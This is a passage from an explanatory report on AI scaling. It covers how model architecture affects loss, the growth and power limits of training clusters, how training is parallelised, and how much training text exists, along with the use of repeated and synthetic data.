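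But even a 3% higher loss is hard to make up by adding parameters. On the 2020 scaling curves, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 5%, so a developer would need almost 50% more parameters, or about 80% more computation, to offset the difference. The experiment shows that models of many shapes work and that size can affect the loss much more than shape, but it doesn't show that a developer can ignore shape when a training run costs millions of dollars.

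Others have disputed the result itself. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) fits separate exponents to depth and width and argues that transformers should be wider rather than deeper. By contrast, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, by Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google (2022), found that extra depth improved results much more than wider feed-forward networks did after models were trained further on specific language tasks. The two studies measure different things, and a shape that hardly changes the loss may still change what a model can do after further training.

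### Designs that change rank with scale

Tay and colleagues compared ten designs, most of them variants of the transformer, in sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained more than 100 models for the same number of steps on the same web text, recorded the loss, and then trained the models further on tasks such as answering questions about a passage.

The ranking of the designs changed with model size. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had designed, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). The Performer uses a form of attention whose compute grows only in proportion to the text's length. Moving from the "base" size to the "large" size lowered the Performer's loss by 2.7% and the standard transformer's by 8.4%. A researcher who tested these designs only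 at a small size could easily have picked one that does worse at a large size.

A standard transformer repeats only the structure of its block, and each copy learns something different. ALBERT repeats the parameters too, so all its layers share one set. Its score on the question-answering test fell from 77 for the small version to 27 for the large one. Tay and colleagues suspect that their version of ALBERT shared too many parameters, because it used the same ones for reading and writing.

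Of the ten designs, the standard transformer improved fastest with computation, though it was not always the best at a given size. Tay and colleagues suggest that this may be why most of the largest models used fairly plain designs. Their ranking did not reliably predict later success, since Switch, the mixture-of-experts design they tested, was among the slowest to improve, and designs of that kind now dominate. They warned that they had scaled the largest version of Switch badly. Giving every model the same number of training steps may also have held back the designs that need more text.

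Two designs can also reach the same loss and differ widely in ability. The largest MLP-Mixer, which combines information from different tokens in fixed patterns instead of using attention, had the same loss (1.61) as a standard transformer with a quarter of its parameters. But it scored 59 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while the transformer scored 78. Many of these tasks require comparing two pieces of text, which is hard without attention.

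### Same data, different architecture

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares Llama, a family of transformers, with Mamba, which has no attention and instead carries a compact running summary of the text from token to token. The paper plots each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions, using more than 6,000 snapshots saved during training. When Llama and Mamba had trained on the same data, their points fell on almost the same curve. Changing the training data moved the curve a long way, but changing the model's size or the optimiser's settings barely moved it.

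The curves show that a Llama and a Mamba with equal loss on general text will do about equally well on the tests. They don't show how much computation each design needs to reach that loss, which is the question for the scaling hypothesis, so they don't prove that architectures scale identically, although people sometimes cite them as proof. The study also compares some models directly. After about 8 billion tokens of the same text, a Llama and a Mamba with about 420 million parameters each had the same loss, to two decimal places, on held-out text from their training source. This was true for each of three sources. A second pair with about 370 million parameters was almost as close. These sizes are too similar to show whether one design gains an advantage as models grow.

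Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that it is hard to argue that other architectures would behave much differently. Tay and colleagues' MLP-Mixer result is a reason for doubt, although they measured task scores after further training, so the two results are not directly comparable. Developers also kept GPT, Llama and Mamba because they worked well as language models, so the similarity among them is little evidence about the designs that were dropped.

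### Design gains that grow with computation

Kaplan and colleagues had already compared transformers with LSTMs on the same text. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones, where a good prediction depends on text further back.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how this difference affects the computation needed for training. They trained a modern transformer, an LSTM, and a "retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule, each in a range of sizes. For each pair of designs, they measured how many times more computation the worse one needs to reach the same loss.

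The modern and retro transformers improved at almost the same rate. Most of the changes since 2017 each saved less than half of the computation, and the saving did not grow with scale. Their benefits also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from all the tested changes, including the switch from the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but together they gave only a 7.9-fold saving. This fits the finding by Hestness and colleagues in 2017 that a better design lowers the error without making it fall faster. It also supports the claim that the details of the block matter little, although some changes, such as the newer normalisation, mainly make training more reliable, which a count of FLOPs does not capture.

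By contrast, the gain from switching from the LSTM to the transformer grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues extend the two curves to 2017 budgets and get a factor of about 77. At a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate a factor of 352 for the step from the LSTM to a retro transformer trained by Kaplan's rule. They estimate that all progress in training methods up to 2023 amounts to a factor of about 3,360, and attribute most of it to this one change.

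The large factors are much less certain than the small ones. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would suit one with about 10 billion. A small error in either slope becomes a large one when extrapolated that far. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The measured rise from 8 to 29 does not depend on the extrapolation, but it could also shrink with better tuning.

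If the trend holds, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have been modest at small budgets and grown as developers spent more. The gains then can't be split into fixed shares for scale and design, because the effect of each depends partly on the other. Repeating a block makes scaling possible because developers can enlarge a model without designing a new block each time. But many other networks also repeat a block, and Tay and colleagues found several that stop improving or get worse as they grow. The scaling hypothesis takes a good design as given, and researchers had to find that design first.

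## How large have training clusters become, and what limits them?

Because a transformer can process a whole training text at once, developers can divide the work among many accelerator chips. A training cluster is a group of these chips connected by links fast enough to train one model together. The largest data centres now hold hundreds of thousands of chips, but the training runs that companies have described in detail used far fewer.

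### Growth since 2019

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compiles public data on about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. Among those that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened, computing speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling about every nine months. Both the number of chips and the speed of each chip grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at a US government laboratory. It had 27,648 chips and needed 13 megawatts (MW) of power. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips, about 300 MW and an estimated $7 billion of hardware. Both power and hardware cost roughly doubled every year. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so they may have missed some large machines.

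Growth has been faster since then. The research group Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from about 80,000 H100 equivalents to 760,000 in May 2026. One H100 equivalent is the peak speed of an H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip.

Colossus 2 led Epoch AI's ranking by power in September 2026, with about 946 MW. By November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI infers many of these figures from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The 10% gap is therefore too small to establish which site has more power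 capacity. Epoch AI still ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

### Installed chips and chips in one run

Colossus 2 holds 110,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips and 440,000 of the newer GB300, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA skaliert bis 10.240 GPUs und Google hält Schritt*. A single training run may not use all of them. Epoch AI lists the site's users as its owner SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic. It also counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre, even if no network connects them.

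Meta had a cluster of about 24,000 H100s when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that pre-training used at most about 16,000 of them. Pilz and colleagues found the same gap across the industry. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company machines were about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required.

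The Chinese company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips (The Decoder, *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*). That is three times as many chips as Meta used, but Meituan did not name the chip maker, so outsiders cannot tell whether its cluster was faster. The claim was also hard to check because Meituan had not yet released the model on the usual public site when The Decoder reported it. Chinese sites remain much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

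### How developers divide a run

A large model does not fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, while an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also stores a gradient for every parameter and running averages of past gradients, which together take up several times as much memory as the parameters. Developers therefore combine several ways of dividing the work among chips.

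- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and different texts to process. After each training step, the groups average their corrections so that all the copies stay identical. They exchange data only once per step, but every group needs enough memory for the whole model.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits each matrix. Every chip multiplies by its own slice, and the chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. This saves memory but requires an exchange in every layer.
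- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips a few consecutive blocks, like stations on an assembly line. The groups pass on only the tokens' vectors, which is little traffic. But the last station is idle until the first text reaches it, and the first station runs out of work before the others. If 8 equally fast stations process 32 portions of text, the whole job takes 39 turns and each station works for 32 of them, so it is idle 18% of the time.
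- **Expert parallelism** places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each expert layer sends every token to the chips that hold its experts and then collects the results. The same exchange happens again when the program works out the corrections.

Developers can also have each chip store only a piece of every matrix and fetch the other pieces just before it needs them. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, a study from NVIDIA, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) use this method to train very large models without a pipeline. Its advantage is that a chip can fetch the next matrix while it is still multiplying by the current one, whereas in tensor parallelism a chip has to calculate a partial result before sending it.

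### Why the links matter as much as the chips

NVIDIA's GB300 system joins 72 chips in a rack. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second within the rack, but only 100 between racks. Developers therefore try to keep tensor and expert parallelism, which require the most frequent exchanges, inside a rack. The averaging in data parallelism can take place across racks because it happens only once per step.

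Fan and colleagues derive a formula for when fetching a matrix slows a chip down. For a matrix spread over many chips, it comes to about

time to multiply / time to fetch ≈ 2sB / (bF)

where s is the number of tokens on the chip, B is the speed of the link in bytes per second, b is the number of bytes per parameter and F is the chip's speed in FLOP per second. The size of the matrix cancels out, because a larger matrix takes proportionally longer both to multiply and to fetch.

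In their largest runs, each chip processed 8,192 tokens at about 1.06 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At one byte per parameter, multiplying by a matrix takes about 14 times as long as fetching one within a rack and 1.5 times as long as fetching one between racks, so the chip can fetch the next matrix in time in both cases. With 4,096 tokens per chip, fetching between racks would take longer than multiplying, and the chip would be idle for part of every layer. A faster chip has the same effect as fewer tokens, because both shorten the multiplication but not the fetch. Doubling chip speed without improving the links could leave much of the extra speed unused.

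Software can hide some of this delay. Fan and colleagues compared their method with an older one on a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model. When they went from 256 to 1,024 chips, speed per chip fell to 79% of its earlier level with the older method and to 98% with the new one. Calculation time stayed about the same, so the older method's slowdown came from communication. At 512 chips, its delays varied widely from step to step, mostly because whole groups had to wait for their slowest member. On 1,024 identical chips, the new method was 1.55 times as fast as the older one.

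### How long one run takes

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The time this needs is

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues give Colossus a peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP per second, which is about 10^15 for each of its chips. They assume a utilisation of 40% for large training runs. With 16,384 chips this gives 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and the run takes about 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reached 55% with a smaller model on 12,288 chips of an older type. At that rate Meta would have needed 49 days.

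The calculation leaves out stoppages. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports that the job stopped 466 times during 54 days of pre-training. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) classes 419 of these stops as unexpected, or one every three hours, and attributes 78% to hardware. One faulty machine can stop the whole job, because no group can begin the next step until it has the corrections from all the others. Developers save copies of the model during training so that they can restart from the latest one.

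If chips in a larger cluster failed at the same rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. But failures may grow more slowly than cluster size. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for Meta's jobs on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. Llama 3 used 16 times as many chips but failed only about three times as often, although the two figures come from separate studies.

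Better recovery has greatly reduced the time lost to each failure. Failures took up 56% of the total time when Meta trained OPT, an earlier model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 chips. With Llama 3, automatic recovery kept useful training time above 90% of the total, and ByteDance later reached 97% over three months on 9,600 chips.

### Measured efficiency at scale

The best public comparison of large clusters is MLPerf Training, a set of tests organized by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies submit the time they take to train a given model, such as DeepSeek-V3, to a target quality. MLCommons (2026) describes the tests as peer-reviewed, but the companies run them on their own systems.

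The next table gives results from the November 2026 round. Most are from Hardwareluxx, and Google reported the time for 256 GB300 chips, on what appears to be the same test. The last column multiplies the number of chips by the time. With perfect scaling, this product would be the same at every cluster size for a given type of chip.

| Chip | Number | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 136 |
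| NVIDIA GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 209 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 236 |
| Google TPU (Ironwood) | 8,192 | 1.70 | 232 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 256 | 16.12 | 69 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |

Training speed rises almost in proportion to the number of chips up to about a thousand, but efficiency falls beyond that. The largest GB300 cluster had 40 times as many chips as the smallest and finished 23 times as fast, an efficiency of 58%. Differences in tuning may explain part of the shortfall, because the smallest cluster belonged to Google's cloud service and the largest to NVIDIA. Google reports 96% efficiency for its own chips in clusters of up to 4,096 but gives no figure for 8,192. Hardwareluxx notes that the round's reinforcement-learning test gained much less from extra chips.

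Software made a large difference here too. In the previous round, in June 2026, NVIDIA reported finishing the DeepSeek-V3 test in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300 chips. Five months later, the same number of chips took a quarter less time. These tests are also far too short to show the effect of hardware failures.

Fan and colleagues report a much higher efficiency of 98.2%. They trained an internal NVIDIA model with 2 trillion parameters on 4,096 GB300 chips and then on 12,288, and the speed per chip fell only from 1,079 to 1,060 trillion FLOP per second. But each chip processed one text of 8,192 tokens per step in both runs, so the batch also tripled, from 34 million to 101 million tokens. When they instead kept the batch at 101 million tokens and doubled the chips from 6,144 to 12,288, efficiency was 91.7%. NVIDIA staff made these measurements on the company's chips with its software, though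 they have published the code.

### The cost of a larger batch

The 98.2% measures how many operations the chips perform per second, which is different from how fast the model learns. A larger batch gives a more accurate average of the corrections, but each doubling helps less than the one before. Kaplan and colleagues used a simple rule for this trade-off. To reach a given loss with a batch of B tokens, training needs

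- (1 + B/B*) times the smallest possible number of tokens, and
- (1 + B*/B) times the smallest possible number of steps,

where B* is the critical batch size. A batch of exactly this size takes twice the minimum of both. If a developer then triples the batch and the number of chips, training takes 4/3 of the minimum number of steps instead of twice the minimum. Each step takes about as long as before, so three times the chips finish only 1.5 times as fast, and they process twice as many tokens to reach the same loss. Efficiency by this measure is 50%, even if every chip runs at full speed.

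Kaplan and colleagues estimated that B* was 1 to 2 million tokens at the end of training for the largest models they could train. B* rises as the loss falls, so it should be larger for current models. Fan and colleagues measured only speed in their largest runs, so their results do not show how much a batch of 101 million tokens would slow learning. A developer who keeps the batch fixed while adding chips avoids this slowdown, but each chip then has fewer tokens to process and, by the formula for fetching a matrix, is more likely to be idle.

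### Power

Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main limit on further growth. Each year, the total speed of leading machines grew by a factor of 2.5 while their speed per watt grew by a factor of 1.34, so their power needs almost doubled. If this continued, the leading machine in mid-2030 would need 9,000 MW, the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses.

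The trend has held so far. Doubling every year from Colossus's 300 MW in March 2025 gives about 950 MW by November 2026, and New Carlisle has 1,037 MW for computing hardware alone. Cooling and other losses typically add 20% to 40%. The largest site under construction that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, which is also close to a yearly doubling. Cooling can also limit a cluster. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI expects enough electrical equipment for 1,500 MW of computing but permanent cooling for only about 1,390 MW, so the owner may need mobile coolers for the rest.

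Companies could get around a local shortage of power by splitting a training run across several sites. But the sites would then have to exchange corrections to the model's weights over long distances, which would make the communication problem harder.

### What the growth of clusters shows

Epoch AI puts the cost of the completed Colossus 2 at $58 billion, so its owner must expect more computation to pay off. The MLPerf results show that companies can make thousands of chips work on one model. But the same chips also answer users' questions, run experiments and train models by reinforcement learning, so the payoff doesn't have to come from larger pre-training runs. Pilz and colleagues attribute part of the growth in company machines to the rising number of users, and describe a cycle in which better models attract customers and investment, which pay for the next machines.

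The computation used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024, while the speed of the largest company machines grew by a factor of 3.0. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to longer training, since the length of the largest runs grew by a factor of 1.4 a year.

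## How many tokens are models trained on, and is there enough text?

Developers now report training models on as many as about 35 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times the 300 billion used for GPT-3.

### Published token counts

Most developers who release a model's weights also say how much text they used. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, compared the documents for 41 such releases with 24 standard disclosure requirements. The amount of data was given for 37 of the releases, but only three met the requirement for the mix of subjects and only two met the requirement for the mix of languages. None gave enough detail on how far the training text overlaps with the tests used to score the model. Newer releases often disclose less than the ones before them, with disclosure scores falling in 11 of 24 comparisons and rising in six.

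The audit leaves out the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose weights are not public. OpenAI and Google did not disclose the dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that each was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, based on an estimated training budget of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the assumption that the companies followed the Chinchilla rule.

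Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). The newest reported figures are no higher. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 32 trillion for its smaller model and 33 trillion for its larger one, and the model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives more than 35 trillion. The table also includes Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from *Kimi K2* (2025), and Arcee's Trinity Large, from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026).

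| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | all | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | all | 15 trillion | 210 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | all | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 8.2 billion | all | 36 trillion | 4,400 |
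| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | over 35 trillion | 730 |

For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters are counted. LongCat-2.0 was trained on 730 tokens for each parameter active on a given token, but only 22 for each parameter in total. The second figure is close to the Chinchilla ratio, but DeepMind derived that ratio from dense models, so it does not show which count to use for mixture-of-experts models.

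Training on many tokens is not enough to produce a modern model. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants and colleagues at Google used up to 2 trillion tokens, more than DeepMind later used for Chinchilla. Their model was a table of how often sequences of up to five words occur. To score a word, the program looked up how often it had followed the previous four. If the sequence was not in the table, the program dropped the earliest word, looked again and multiplied the score by 0.4. More text improved the translations, but the model could use only the previous four words as context. It also could not apply what it had counted for one phrase to another with a similar meaning.

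### Why small models get so much text

The Chinchilla rule gives the cheapest way to train a model to a given loss. But developers also pay to run the model for its users. Each token that the model reads or writes in use takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 in training. Over the model's lifetime this comes to

total FLOP ≈ 6ND + 2NT

where N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and T is the number of tokens the model processes for users. A smaller model makes both terms cheaper per token, but needs more training text to reach the same loss.

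The best model for Gopher's budget had a predicted loss of 1.97. The corrected Chinchilla equation also shows what smaller models would need to reach that loss:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training computation | Computation per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 36 billion | 3.4 trillion | 1.26 | 0.5 |
| 18 billion | 24 trillion | 4.5 | 0.25 |

The 36-billion-parameter model takes 26% more compute to train, but saves that much after processing about 2.1 trillion tokens for users. Shrinking the model further soon requires much more training compute. A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters is too small to reach a loss of 1.97, however much text it is trained on.

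This trade-off explains why Meta gave its 8-billion-parameter model as much text as its 70-billion-parameter one. Other small models have similar ratios. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 11.2 trillion tokens for the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and about 6 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Villalobos and colleagues note that developers exceed the Chinchilla ratio by less with their largest models, because the extra training costs more. The training computation of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, implies about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter.

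Reiner Pope, who worked on chips at Google and now runs the chip company MatX, argued in 2026 that reinforcement learning pushes the ratio further. In this kind of training, the model writes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Writing them takes computation in proportion to model size, so a smaller model saves money here too. Pope made the argument in a lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in MatX.

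Pope assumes that a developer should spend about the same on pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving users. He bases this on a rule of thumb that when one cost rises as another falls, their sum is often lowest where the two are equal. All three costs are proportional to the model's size, so size cancels out of the comparison. Generating a token takes fewer operations than training on one but uses the chips less efficiently, so he treats the cost per token as roughly equal. Each of the three should then use about the same number of tokens.

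Pope estimates that a leading model processes 50 million tokens a second for two months, or roughly 200 trillion tokens, though he calls this guesswork. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, the Chinchilla rule recommends only 2 trillion training tokens, so the developer would train on a hundred times the recommended amount. Patel had heard a figure of 150 trillion training tokens but named no source.

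The Chinchilla equation allows a rough check. For a given loss, the total cost is lowest when

U/D = (αA/N^α) / (βB/D^β) − 1

where U is the amount of later use, counted as the number of pre-training tokens that would cost the same. When U is zero, this is the ordinary Chinchilla condition. For a model with 100 billion parameters that processes 200 trillion tokens for users, at Pope's costs, the best amount of training text is about 70 trillion tokens. Another 200 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, each costing one and a half times as much as a pre-training token, raises it to about 130 trillion. That is 65 times the Chinchilla amount, so Pope's factor of one hundred is plausible if his guess about traffic is right. But the calculation applies an equation fitted to much smaller dense models, and no published count comes near 130 trillion.

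### How much text exists

Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, forecast when developers will have used all public text written by people. They estimate that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they arrive at a central estimate of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion.

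Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues assume that, after removing duplicates, developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without making their models much worse. They also assume that repeating text can multiply its value by up to five. With both adjustments, they estimate an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. The forecast combines this trend with a slower one based on the growth of computation. In the central estimate, datasets become as large as the supply of text in 2028, and the full range is 2026 to 2032. If developers train at five times the Chinchilla ratio, this happens about a year earlier.

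At the old growth rate, datasets would have reached about 58 trillion tokens by 2026, so the published counts are behind the trend. If growth at that rate resumed from 36 trillion, datasets would reach 400 trillion in about 2029, still within the forecast range. If the rumoured figure of 150 trillion is true, the leading companies are ahead of the trend. Published counts also include repeated and machine-written text, so they overstate how much human text developers have used.

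Good text may run short well before all text does. Applying the 10% to 40% range to Common Crawl leaves 13 to 52 trillion tokens, about as many as the largest published training runs used. Buying new text would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing full time would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Social networks and messaging services hold far more, but using private messages would violate their writers' privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

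### Repeating and rewriting text

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as training on the same total amount of new text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 3 billion parameters, where two passes over 200 billion tokens gave nearly the same performance as one pass over 400 billion. On a broad knowledge test, the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, was 3.19 with repetition and 3.17 without.

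Muennighoff and colleagues' equation assumes that the benefit of repetition levels off at the same multiple of the original text for every model. Qin and colleagues tested this assumption with models of up to 600 million parameters. They varied the fresh text from 30 million to 30 billion tokens and added up to 120 billion tokens of repeated or paraphrased text. A model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases, turning each document into questions, tables and other formats. They changed one term of the Chinchilla equation:

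L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

Here D is the fresh text, D′ is the added text and η is the value of an added token compared with a fresh one. If η is 1, repeated or paraphrased text is as good as new text, and if it is 0, the text is worthless. They found that η falls as a developer adds more:

η = (R/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R)), where r = D′/D

The constant R is the most that added text can be worth, as a multiple of the original corpus, however much the developer adds. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted R for repetition is about 4, so three extra passes are worth about 2.1 times the original corpus in fresh text.

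The ceiling falls as the model grows or gets more fresh text per parameter. The table gives values calculated from the published constants, at 20 tokens per parameter. Those for 3 billion and 7 billion parameters are extrapolations.

| Parameters | Ceiling for repetition | Ceiling for paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 100 million | 8 | 7 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 billion | 2 | 0.1 |
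| 7 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Paraphrasing the training text works better than repeating it for very small models, while repetition works better for larger ones. When there is less fresh text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, paraphrasing can remain better up to about 600 million parameters. Paraphrasing stops helping at 7 billion parameters or more, or when there is at least four times as much text as the rule recommends. Qin and colleagues recommend four passes over the text only for models of around 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio, and fewer for larger models.

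These results suggest that repeating data helps little when a model is trained far past the Chinchilla ratio. For Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, the fitted ceiling for repetition is about 0.2, so no number of extra passes would be worth more than about 3 trillion fresh tokens. This may be because a small model has already learned most of what it can from that much text.

But the extrapolation is long. As a test, Qin and colleagues fitted the equation only to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters, then predicted the losses of models up to 20 times as large, with a typical error of about 8%. They consider this a clean transfer, but the error is large compared with the small changes in loss that come from scaling. Their paraphrasing model was also small and mostly changed the format of a document, so the result is weak evidence about text from a stronger model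 that adds explanations or corrects mistakes.

Rewriting text also worked better than repeating it in an experiment on a small model with very little text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) gave a model with 400 million parameters only 1.2 billion tokens of human text, 15% of the Chinchilla amount. Repetition stopped helping after about 15 passes, at an average accuracy of 47.3% on nine tests. Rewriting the documents with a method called RePro raised accuracy to 49.1%, which closed 44% of the gap to a model with unlimited fresh text.

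### Text written by other models

Developers of much larger models also rely on machine-written text. Trinity Large's training data included about 8 trillion tokens of it. Web and question-answering text makes up only about a quarter of the 21.6 terabytes of data released with *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models. Most of the rest is worked mathematics, code reasoning, planning, games and rewritten documents. These proportions are based on file size and may differ from those used in training, because a developer can use some files more often than others.

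*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and uses only synthetic text. Its largest dense model has 600 million parameters and was trained on about 160 billion tokens. On a range of tests, the paper's models matched or came close to others trained on 80 to 700 times as many tokens, though their token counts exclude the text used to train the models that generated their data. The test results are stronger evidence than a lower loss would be, because machine-written text can be easier to predict.

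Villalobos and colleagues describe the evidence for synthetic text as mixed. If models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, rare features of human writing can disappear and the models' output becomes more uniform. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic text has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the result and discard mistakes. Ordinary prose usually has no such check, so a model may learn another model's errors.

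### Why a token is not a fixed unit

The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens from a tokenizer that can join several words into one token. With any of the other tokenizers in its comparison, the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens. Sirovatka and colleagues tried a similar tokenizer for Trinity. It used 29% fewer tokens for English, but they found no improvement in the models trained with it, so they kept an ordinary one.

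Repetition also inflates the token count. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the raw size of each source and its "effective" size after repetition. The developers gave some sources zero passes, which means they found the text but chose not to use it.

Quality filtering changes the value of a token the most. An early and much-discussed example was phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters that Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft described in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023). Its dataset of only about 7 billion tokens combined code selected for its teaching value with textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, and beat much larger models. But the exercises had nearly the same form as the test problems, so the score may overstate how well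 the method works for programming in general.

Strict filtering of broad web text has helped but hasn't replaced scale. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment by Marion and colleagues (2023) in which models did best when trained on about half of an already cleaned web dataset. The filtering improved the models less than tripling the amount of data did.

How strictly to filter text also depends on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compares ways of selecting web documents at training budgets from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. Training on documents that resemble the test questions took 4.7 times less computation than training on unfiltered text to reach the same performance, and 2.1 times less than training on a widely used filtered dataset. Part of this gain comes from choosing documents to match the tests. The best filter became less strict as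 models grew, because a strict filter leaves too little text for a large model, which then has to train on the same documents repeatedly, while a looser filter supplies new text of lower quality.

A scaling curve applies only to the corpus and filter used to fit it. A developer who doubles the token count by adding text the filter had rejected will probably gain less than the curve predicts.

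## How much of the progress in released models is due to scale?

Comparing two released models rarely shows how much scale helped, because companies usually change the size, training data, design and post-training together. Rogers and Luccioni point out that developers who find a weakness in a model often collect or write data to fix it. The next model then improves partly because of that data, even if it is also larger.

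Researchers use statistics to try to separate the effect of scale from other causes of progress. Some compare hundreds of models and estimate how test scores vary with training computation, release date and developer. Others measure how quickly the computation needed for a given score falls, which shows how much developers gain from better methods and data.

### Splitting test scores into causes

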